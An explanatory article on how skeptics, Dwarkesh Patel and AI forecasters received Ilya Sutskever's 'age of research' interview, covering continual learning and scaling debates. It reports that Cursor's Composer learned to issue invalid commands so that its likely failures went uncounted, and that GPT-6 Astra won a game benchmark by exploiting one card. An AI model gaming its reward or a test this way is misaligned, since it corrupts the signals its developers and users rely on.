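# How skeptics, Dwarkesh Patel and AI forecasters received Ilya Sutskever's "age of research" interview

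## What Sutskever said in November 2025, and how he qualified it

Ilya Sutskever is a machine learning researcher who helped start the current era of AI and later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 25 November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was moving from an "age of scaling", in which companies improved their systems mainly by making them bigger, back to an "age of research". Long-standing critics of the industry's methods took this as an insider agreeing with them. Forecasters who expected human-level AI within a few years had to decide whether to change their predictions. Within three days Sutskever had posted a clarification on X, which people also disagreed about.

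His record explains much of the attention. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped set off the boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left after taking part in the short-lived removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its one declared goal is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human experts in practically every field. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI had raised more than $7 billion and had released no notable model or research paper. Outsiders have therefore had to judge Sutskever's ideas mostly by what he says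 about them. A month after the SiliconANGLE article, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near.

Patel interviews AI researchers at length, and his own view was that AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. In the transcript, which he published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the two agree about a good deal, though Patel often presses for a sharper claim than Sutskever wants to make.

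### Back to research, "just with big computers"

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping the same basic method. For most of the period Sutskever had in mind, companies scaled pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

Sutskever said that researchers before 2020 tinkered and looked for interesting results. That changed with OpenAI's GPT-3 and the "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and computing power. He told Patel that companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. Adding more of these inputs made the model better, while research offered no such assurance. He dated an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025, with research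 now returning. He said that everybody did the same thing during the scaling years, which left the industry with "more companies than ideas".

He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that pre-training will run out of text because the supply is finite, although he allowed that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training with its Gemini models. The second was that the systems are already enormous. He said another hundredfold increase "would be different, for sure," but he did not think it would transform everything. He offered no measurement to support this and did not say how large a difference would count as a transformation, so the prediction is hard to score.

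Sutskever's dates for these periods are loose. About a year before the interview, he told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery". In the interview, he placed most of the 2010s in the age of research. His idea was the same both times, and the exact dates probably don't matter much.

Sutskever also did not claim that companies would stop buying computers. He said they had already moved from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score. In the simple form he described, a model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer. A grader scores the answer, and that one score is the training signal for every step. This takes a lot of computing power for a small amount of learning per attempt. Based on posts he had seen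 on Twitter, he believed that companies now spent more on RL than on pre-training. He was reluctant to call this scaling, and wanted people to ask whether it was the most productive use of the computers.

Sutskever argued that new ideas need less computing power than people assume. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 for any one experiment. Patel objected that the transformer became important only because others validated it at larger and larger sizes, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also cited estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total by then. Sutskever replied that rivals spread their computing power over products and many lines of work. He may be right, but one would expect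 the head of a smaller laboratory to believe this.

Later events fit the interview reasonably well. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a partnership that would increase the laboratory's computing power by an order of magnitude. Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He had described the same sequence to Patel, in which researchers find an idea on modest hardware and then scale it up.

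### Test scores and the two students

The interview's opening puzzle was that models did very well on difficult tests while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". Sutskever gave an example from programming, in which a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologizes and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologizes again and brings back the first.

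He guessed that RL might make models too single-minded, or that the trouble might lie in how companies choose what to train on. In pre-training they don't have to choose, because they use all the text they can get. For RL they have to construct practice tasks, and a team that wants impressive scores at launch will, perhaps without meaning to, construct tasks that resemble the tests. Patel joked that the researchers were the ones doing the real "reward hacking" (gaming a score instead of doing the job).

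The second guess explains the gap only if models are poor at generalization, the ability to apply what they have learned to situations unlike their training. Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer and practices for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorizing every proof technique. The other finds the subject fun, practices for 100 hours, and also does very well. Patel, when asked who would have the better career, chose the second student, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more extreme, because companies collect every existing competition problem and then generate more.

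The analogy explains well why a high score can mislead. If someone has drilled for an exam on that scale, an employer can infer little from the result about how they will handle work that looks nothing like the exam. The analogy is much less useful for working out what to do about the problem. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. Patel suggested that pre-training might already give models the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever said that pre-training data was natural and vast, that its effects were very hard to reason about, and that he saw no real human equivalent.

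Patel also raised two options that the analogy leaves open. A company could keep adding practice tasks until they cover taste and judgment as well as contest problems, or it could look for a method that lets a model get better at one thing by learning another. Sutskever's position depends on the first option being inadequate, which the story of the students cannot establish.

### "Dramatically worse than people"

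Sutskever made his strongest statement on the subject after a long exchange about emotions. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate but could no longer make decisions, even about which socks to wear. Sutskever compared emotions to what RL researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

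The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), a news report published the following day, gave value functions their own section as a step toward the next level of intelligence. Sutskever gave them less weight. He told Patel that value functions would make RL more efficient, but that anything they can do can also be done without them, only more slowly. The most fundamental thing, he said, was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

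Patel split the complaint into two parts. The first was sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example or attempt. The second was how people can be taught at all without a checkable score for each lesson, as when a junior researcher picks up a mentor's way of thinking from conversation and shared code. Sutskever mainly addressed the first. He said evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years, but it could hardly explain their ability to learn mathematics or programming, which are recent. If people learn those quickly and reliably too, then perhaps they "just have better machine learning, period".

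He took humans as proof that a better method exists, but cautioned that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. He had opinions about what the method is but would not share them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He gave a small hint in July 2026, when he said that SSI was studying "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions" (quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*).

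The argument supports the claim that more efficient learning is possible. It leaves open whether inefficient learners could do the same work given enough data and computing power.

### The fifteen-year-old, and 5 to 20 years

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Sutskever thought the term had misled the field. He said people coined it in reaction to "narrow" programs that could beat a chess champion and do nothing else. Pre-training then made the term seem natural, because more pre-training improved a model at nearly everything at once. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and depend on continual learning, as when they get better at a job. For an AI, continual learning would mean lasting improvement from experience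 after deployment.

Sutskever pictured superintelligence as "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would not know very much, but it could become a programmer or a doctor, and its release would include a period of trial and error. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn every job rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever agreed.

Patel pointed out that progress could be fast, since such a learner might become as good as Sutskever at AI research and improve itself. Even if it did not, copies working throughout the economy could pool what each had learned, which human workers cannot do. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but would not say how rapid. He expected diminishing returns from large numbers of identical AI researchers, because research needs people who think differently from one another.

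Patel then asked when a system that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, would arrive. "I think like 5 to 20," Sutskever said, and confirmed that he meant years. Counted from the interview, that runs from late 2030 to late 2045. He attached no probabilities and did not say which end he favored. He was forecasting the learner he had just described, so the range is not a direct forecast of when existing methods might automate a particular job. The near end was only five years off, sooner than one might expect from someone who thinks a basic ingredient is missing.

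### The post on X

By 28 November Sutskever had written on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder updated its report to say that he "walks back his comments about the end of scaling", though its next sentence used the milder verb "clarifies". Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who doubts that language models will lead to AGI soon, did not see the post as a retreat, because Bouchard thought the point had come across in the interview. Bouchard's summary from the day of release already included the view that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without being transformative.

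Most of the transcript favors Bouchard. Besides the remark about a hundredfold increase, Sutskever told Patel about an hour in that what people are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out", but he immediately added, "It will continue to improve, but it will also not be 'it'". The post makes nearly the same point. The Decoder originally summarized him as saying that more computing power and data no longer guarantee progress. That claim is stronger than anything he told Patel, and it made the post look like a retreat.

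Sutskever did change what he said about stalling, though. In the interview, Patel introduced the word, asking what it would mean if the other companies continued with the current approach for a couple of years and "it stalls out". Sutskever did not reject the premise. He said that "stalling out will look like…", then broke off and described companies that all resemble one another and earn "stupendous" revenue, perhaps without profit. Listeners therefore had some grounds for expecting a plateau, but three days later he said that progress would not stall.

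The two statements are consistent if progress toward a human-like learner peters out while the models themselves keep getting better and more useful. Sutskever probably meant this, but he never put it that way. This reading also makes his thesis harder to test. On the post's version, a year of strong gains from existing methods would not count against him, but it would count against him if those methods produced the learner he said nobody yet knows how to build.

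## Patel's argument that AI cannot learn on the job

In the interview, Sutskever credited Patel with having "advocated for continual learning more than other people". Patel had made his case on 2 June 2025, in an essay on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He was answering people who believed that the models of that time would transform the economy even if AI progress stopped. He wrote that large companies were slow to adopt them because it was "genuinely hard" to get normal human labor out of a language model, not because managers were stodgy.

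### Notes for the next student

Patel's evidence came from the more than 100 hours he estimated he had spent building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, picked out clips to post, and drafted essays with him passage by passage. These short, self-contained jobs that take in text and produce text should suit a language model better than almost anything else, but he rated the results "5/10".

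Patel complained that the model stays at 5/10, whereas a new human editor might start there and improve. He allowed that models may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but he thought people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice. His editors had become very good by noticing things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

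Models do learn within a session. Patel described drafting an essay with a model whose first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its next suggestions were good. The model lost this improvement when the session ended, because the lesson existed only in the text of the conversation (the model's "context"). A conversation does not change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that hold its skills.

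Patel considered ways around this problem. One is for the user to write better instructions, which he compared to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without practice. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Software can also compress a long session into a summary, as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code does. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

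The remaining way Patel considered for AI to learn on the job was extra RL training. This requires someone to build a practice environment and a scoring method for each small part of a job, which nobody had to do for his editors. A smarter model might one day turn a user's comments into its own practice problems, but he thought this sounded very hard and doubted it would work across different kinds of tasks.

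The saxophone comparison is a little unfair, since playing an instrument is a physical skill that people can barely put into words, and plenty of office work is easier to write down. The essay-drafting example is better evidence, because the model could use the information but had no way to keep it.

Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him on the podcast that even then, white-collar tasks would be automated within five years, because companies could collect data on each one. Patel would also take an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He would take the same bet that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as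 a person. An AI video editor, for example, would meet that standard if, after six months, it understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

### Why a slow start could end in an explosion

The same argument made Patel expect enormous change once models could learn on the job. A model's copies could then pool their lessons, a possibility he later raised with Sutskever, so one model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought it might become a superintelligence quite rapidly, with no further improvement in its algorithms. He did not expect this to come as a surprise, because AI companies release things quickly and the public would see a broken early version first.

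He also thought the odds of AGI favored this decade. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, a pace that supplies of chips, electricity and money could not sustain much beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the chance of AGI in any given year would drop. His even-odds dates therefore came with a very wide range of possible outcomes, from superintelligence in 2028 to a fairly normal world in the 2040s.

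### Greenblatt: 3,300 lifetimes in one training run

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay and had a similar date in mind for when things would "go crazy". He disagreed that RL differs in kind from the way people learn. His best guess was that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly, from a colleague's reaction or by checking the outcome themselves, and then learn a lot from that one case. Someone could train a model on the same signals. It would work less well because models are worse at checking their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing the check, and because they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt considered both weaknesses matters of degree, and both were improving.

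He added that Patel's podcast tools probably needed only some fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a bit of RL, which no company had yet packaged as an easy feature. He thought something other than learning was holding models back in most useful work. When they programmed without supervision, they could not match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or managed the long task badly.

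In his reply, Greenblatt also gave a calculation that makes human-level learning look like a strange thing to forecast. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected companies to run training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is about 3,300 times as many. If a company had an algorithm that learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, using the same amount of computation as a brain, it could fit 3,300 lifetimes of learning into a single training run. Greenblatt thought the result would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. So models must either learn less from each experience than people do, or need far more computing power to learn as much.

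Greenblatt expected companies to fully automate AI research before their models could learn from as little data as the best humans do. He thought they would make up for inefficient learning with huge numbers of practice environments, and by training a skill once and using it in every copy. If he is right, an AI that learns exactly as well as a human video editor, and costs the same, would be a brief stage. He also pointed out that if efficient learning needs a lot of computing power, Patel's idea of pooling what a million copies learn on the job would be very expensive, and the intelligence explosion would be slower.

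The estimate of the brain's computation is the weak part of the argument. It assumes 3 × 10²³ operations over 30 years (about a billion seconds), or 3 × 10¹⁴ per second. Sutskever's caution about neurons applies here. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, a training run would use only about as much computation as three 30-year lifetimes, and the argument would lose most of its force.

### Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo: better notes, faster research

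In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that a good part of the problem was a "Skill Issue" on the user's part. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save a set of good examples and load them at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps undoing an improvement, a comment in the code can explain why it is there, as human programmers do. Mowshowitz also wasn't sure that Patel's analogy of teaching the saxophone through written notes held up. He thought teachers would do much better if their notes could run to hundreds of thousands of words, and if they could rewind time and try each version on the same student in the same state of mind.

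Mowshowitz also thought that Patel was comparing models with people whose training had been very expensive. An American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and many employees lose money for their employers for years. Hardly anyone had put that much effort into adapting a model to one job, because a better model would come along soon. If progress stalled, the effort would become worthwhile. This is a good objection to the 25% estimate, which assumes that people would not do much more with the models they had. Mowshowitz conceded that continual learning was still unsolved, but he was inclined to bet that both of Patel's milestones would come sooner than Patel predicted.

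His fixes work for anything a user can write down or show in examples. They help less with an employee's tacit sense of what works, which was Patel's main concern. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suspected that limitations like this hold until someone finds a "magic trick", such as RL on chains of thought, the training that produced step-by-step reasoning models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI itself to work out how to learn on the job. His forecast differed seriously from Patel's only on when this would happen. Patel's even-odds date was 2032, and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in early 2028, which he thought was roughly as hard as doing the taxes. He reasoned that superhuman programmers would speed up AI research, and that fully automated research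 would speed it up further, so an advance that felt like it belonged in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. *AI 2027* described an unglamorous route to it, in which a company retrains its model on fresh data, including data from real jobs, every week and then every day, until better methods replace this.

### What Sutskever endorsed

Sutskever called Patel's emphasis on continual learning "an important and correct thing". He agreed with Patel about what the finished system should be like, which he compared to an eager 15-year-old. But he did not endorse Patel's estimates, and he identified a different missing ingredient.

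An exchange about learning to drive shows the difference. Patel observed that a teenager learns from the car and the road, without anyone scoring each turn. Sutskever replied that the teenager can already sense reliably how well they are driving, and learns so fast that ten hours is enough. On this view, letting a model keep learning after release would not achieve much by itself, because a model that generalizes badly could practice every day and draw the wrong lesson each time. Patel's worry still matters, because even a model that generalized perfectly would be a poor employee if it forgot what it learned each day.

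Like Greenblatt, Sutskever pointed to self-checking and to how much a learner gets from each attempt. But Greenblatt expected existing methods to keep improving on both, while Sutskever thought nobody yet knew how to build a learner that generalizes reliably.

Patel and Sutskever also disagreed about who would benefit. Patel asked why the first company with such a learner would not dominate every market, since it could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever expected companies to specialize. One might spend heavily on becoming superb at litigation, for example, and others would not want to repeat all that learning. Patel was not convinced, though a week later he too was arguing against the idea that one company would run away with the lead.

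### "Pre-baking" skills

Patel (2025) made this argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay dated 2 December 2025. He began by noting that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build RL environments in which models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He called this "pre-baking". He argued that pre-baking is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

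Patel's best example came from a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why people hire human assistants, who can learn such tasks from a few remarks. No lab, he argued, wants to build a training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides and then another for the next small task.

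Patel anticipated Kokotajlo's answer, that companies need this clumsy training only to build an automated researcher, which will then solve learning. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would find an algorithm that people had been seeking for most of a century. He also thought a company with that plan would not need to teach its models to make consultants' slides.

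That last inference is weak, because a company that expects a human-like learner in three years can still earn money from models that make slides in the meantime. One reader made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, arguing that OpenAI's hiring of finance workers to produce training data might only mean that it wanted to sell specialized models to rich customers. Another reader suggested that practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn, and proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release. If they do, pre-baking and on-the-job learning are not really alternatives.

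Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, which is compatible with his earlier date of 2032. He expected no single breakthrough and thought rivals would copy any advance within months. He expected learning from deployment to have diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant would see little that the others had missed.

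### Continual learning in late 2026

A company can make a released model learn by updating its weights or by letting it keep notes while the weights stay fixed. Both methods have advanced since Patel's essays.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does the former with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people using the current version, turns their reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, and tests whether anything has got worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits survived in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to cheat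 by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failures from counting against it.

This is more frequent than the daily retraining in *AI 2027*, and it is a limited version of Patel's pooled learning. However, everyone gets the same Composer, which has learned what users in general like but nothing lasting about any one person's project. Jackson and colleagues said they were exploring versions for particular organizations.

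Repeated updating can also cause what researchers call forgetting. A network keeps old and new skills in the same weights, so changes that help with new data can damage what it learned earlier. Retraining on everything avoids this but is expensive, and the old data may no longer exist. Bosch faced the problem with maintenance models that had to cover 25 product configurations over five years. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, found that methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Those systems are far simpler than language models, so the result is weak evidence about how hard the problem is at Cursor's scale. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company to build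 agents that learn continuously, but has not yet demonstrated a cure in a leading language model.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) also tested note-taking in *Continual Learning Bench*, which gives models sequences of related tasks in which early experience should help later. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and the database changes halfway through. The researchers compared each system's score with its own score when it started every task afresh, and expressed the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context had the highest gain, at 25.4%, while the same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. Models often kept relying on early conclusions after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

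Newer models learn more from practice. The research group Epoch AI has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game with 21 objectives, while keeping notes. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other leading models gained two or three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised average scores above the human median. It had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, as Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported, and Epoch AI now bans the card. An outside auditor thought the setup understated what models could learn, so the five-objective gain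 may be an underestimate.

These results make Greenblatt's view that the gap is one of degree look more plausible, along with his emphasis on sample efficiency. ARC Prize runs a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer interactions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. But this is learning within one environment, and Patel was asking for six months of learning. *Continual Learning Exam*, an October benchmark that tested eleven leading model variants with frozen weights, found that lasting improvement across tasks was still a key challenge (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026).

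Patel's own podcast now offers some support for Mowshowitz. A sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an AI that reads a file of Patel's preferences, suggests edits and picks out clips, which is one of the jobs at which he had rated AI 5/10. But this is an advertisement, and Patel still reviews the clips and employs editors. In the discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models still "can't check themselves well enough", which was the other half of Greenblatt's diagnosis.

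The deadline for the tax forecast is 2028. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, which is good progress but a long way from a week of chasing receipts. In November 2026, Patel still maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that missing learning abilities limit what models can do at work, and he rejected the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. But by then he expected superintelligence by 2030, through the automated research he had found very implausible a year earlier.

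## Marcus and other skeptics claim vindication

Patel thought language models lacked one important ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, has argued for much longer that neural networks cannot reach AGI on their own, however large they are. Just after the interview came out, he wrote in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste* that nothing in the interview should surprise anyone who had followed him. He took Sutskever to be saying that scaling was flattening out and that AI needed new techniques. He also thought Sutskever was open to neurosymbolic AI (systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules) and to innateness (structure that designers build in so the system does not have to learn it). Marcus said he had covered essentially all of this in a 2018 paper and a 2022 essay.

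He then made a rough estimate that the delay had cost about a trillion dollars, much of it spent on Nvidia's chips and on salaries. He wrote that the money was "perhaps wasted" and that pure scaling might yet work "somehow magically". Skeptics had made similar claims in November 2024, when Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Marcus was less guarded in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written after NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference, met in December 2025. He wrote of the idea that scaling would produce general intelligence: "I said it would never work. It didn't."

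### What Marcus wrote in 2018 and 2022

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten weaknesses of the method, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to new situations and its inability to tell causes from correlations. He thought many of them came from one underlying problem, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, for example giving 14 for 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. Marcus thought deep learning still had no general solution to this failure outside the "training space", and considered it the main reason to look for other routes to AGI.

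He wanted researchers to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic methods, and to look for ideas by studying what children are born with. He most feared that the field would get stuck on a method that brought easy gains and neglect riskier work.

At least one of Marcus's examples is out of date. In *Deep Learning*, he invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can use the word as soon as they hear the definition, but he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition. Language models now do this easily.

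The 2018 paper predates OpenAI's GPT models and hardly discusses scaling, which Marcus took up in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws for how well a model predicts words. Marcus argued that predicting words better is not the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observations, which might stop holding. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis told GPT-3 about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, it continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." His evidence for symbolic methods included a contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1.

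His point about measurement has held up well. Kaplan found a power law, in which each further cut in error of a given percentage requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. Returns by that measure diminish from the start, so the value of further scaling depends on whether lower error keeps bringing abilities that people want.

Marcus's timing has held up less well. In 2025 he described his 2022 essay as arguing that the scaling laws would "eventually" reach diminishing returns. But the essay said that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and a year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far better than GPT-3. He had also written in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Someone who repeats a warning without a date will look right whenever progress slows. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in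 the 2022 essay. He may have meant its use for language models, because his 2018 paper opens with the AI researcher François Chollet saying in December 2017 that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" on vision and speech.

### The claims against the transcript

The interview supports Marcus's claim about generalization. He quoted Sutskever's remark that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", which is much the same complaint Marcus had drawn from his example of even and odd numbers. Sutskever also agreed that new ideas are needed and shared Marcus's concern about neglected research. In 2022 Marcus had quoted the linguist Emily Bender saying that overpromises about models like GPT-3 "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other work. Sutskever used a similar phrase with Patel, saying that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room".

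On other points, Marcus attributed too much to Sutskever. Sutskever expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, and he repeated this in the post on X that The Decoder reported three days later. Marcus also wrote that Sutskever now recognized the unsolved problems with planning and hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact), but Sutskever did not discuss either.

Sutskever's view of innateness was mixed. He credited evolution with much of people's ability to see and move, and suggested that it had also hard-coded the way emotions guide decisions. He felt strongly that people's concern for their social standing was "baked in" too, though he had no satisfying idea of how a genome could specify something so abstract. But he also argued that evolution can hardly explain how well people learn mathematics and programming, which counts against building in more knowledge. He concluded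 that what makes people good learners is "probably not so much a complicated prior" (a prior is what a learner assumes before seeing any data) as some more fundamental principle.

Marcus could reply that some of what he wants to build in is also general. In 2018 he discussed the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on how infants represent objects, space and time, but he himself proposed machinery for representing variables, as algebra does. Such machinery would be as useful for calculus as for anything in an infant's world. It could conceivably be the principle Sutskever had in mind, but nothing Sutskever said identifies it.

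The transcript does not support Marcus's claim that Sutskever is open to neurosymbolic AI. In more than an hour and a half, Sutskever does not mention symbols or hybrid systems, and he never uses the phrase "new inductive constraints", which Marcus put in quotation marks. Marcus made the claim while introducing someone else's summary of the interview, so the mistake may have come from that summary.

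Sutskever showed no sign of a conversion to hybrid systems in the last ten minutes, when Patel asked about other training methods and how he chooses ideas. He talked about self-play, in which AI agents train by competing with one another, and then listed ideas he thought took the right inspiration from the brain: the artificial neuron, learning from experience, and the distributed representation, in which a network spreads a concept over many units. These are founding ideas of neural networks, and researchers have traditionally contrasted distributed representations with symbols. Earlier, when Patel said that value functions might be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, Sutskever replied that this sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning", and that it might be difficult, "but nothing deep learning can't do". He was talking about one technical problem, so the remark isn't a considered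 position on AGI, but it would be surprising from a convert to hybrid systems.

Marcus also did not discuss two of Sutskever's forecasts that fit badly with his account. Sutskever predicted a superhuman learner in 5 to 20 years and "stupendous" revenue for companies that stalled. He was doubtful about those companies' profits, which is closer to Marcus's view of the industry.

### Where the skeptics disagreed

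Yarrow Bouchard welcomed the interview as evidence against reaching AGI through scaling, but thought Sutskever was far too optimistic about reaching it through research. If AGI only requires more computing power, forecasters can estimate its arrival by extending a trend, but they can't do this if it depends on unsolved research problems. Bouchard saw no good basis for expecting those problems to be solved soon.

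A few weeks before the interview, Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Three days after the interview, Bouchard lowered this to well under 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034. Bouchard based the argument on how slowly AI learns. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, first copied human games and then needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league. Even if a human professional needs 23 years, as Bouchard generously assumed, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argued that companies could not make up the difference with more data because the data for many skills does not exist. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions.

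This is a good argument that scaling alone won't be enough, but it doesn't justify odds of 1 in 5,000. If nobody can predict when researchers will solve a fundamental problem, it's a mistake to be nearly certain that they won't solve it within nine years.

Another critic objected that Sutskever forecast a machine that learns like a person without saying how anyone would build it. Sutskever kept his ideas about the method to himself, yet much of the conversation assumed that someone would succeed. His observation that humans already learn this way does not answer the objection, since birds had shown that flight was possible long before anyone could have said when people would build an airplane.

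Bouchard guessed that SSI did not yet have any great ideas that its rivals lacked, and that secrecy conveniently hid this. Sutskever has a financial interest in what he says. When he made similar remarks in 2024, a journalist pointed out that SSI had much less money than its competitors, so it would benefit if people believed that ideas mattered more than scale. This interest is a reason to give his word less weight, especially on how little computing power research needs. It matters less for his claim about generalization, which people with no stake in SSI can test.

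Richard Sutton has a different objection. Marcus listed him among the researchers who no longer thought pure scaling could work, alongside Sutskever, Chollet and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning. Patel interviewed Sutton and summarized his position in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) as being that language models cannot learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however much companies scale them. Sutton expects that once this architecture exists, an agent will learn continually, as animals do, with no separate training phase, and today's language models will be obsolete.

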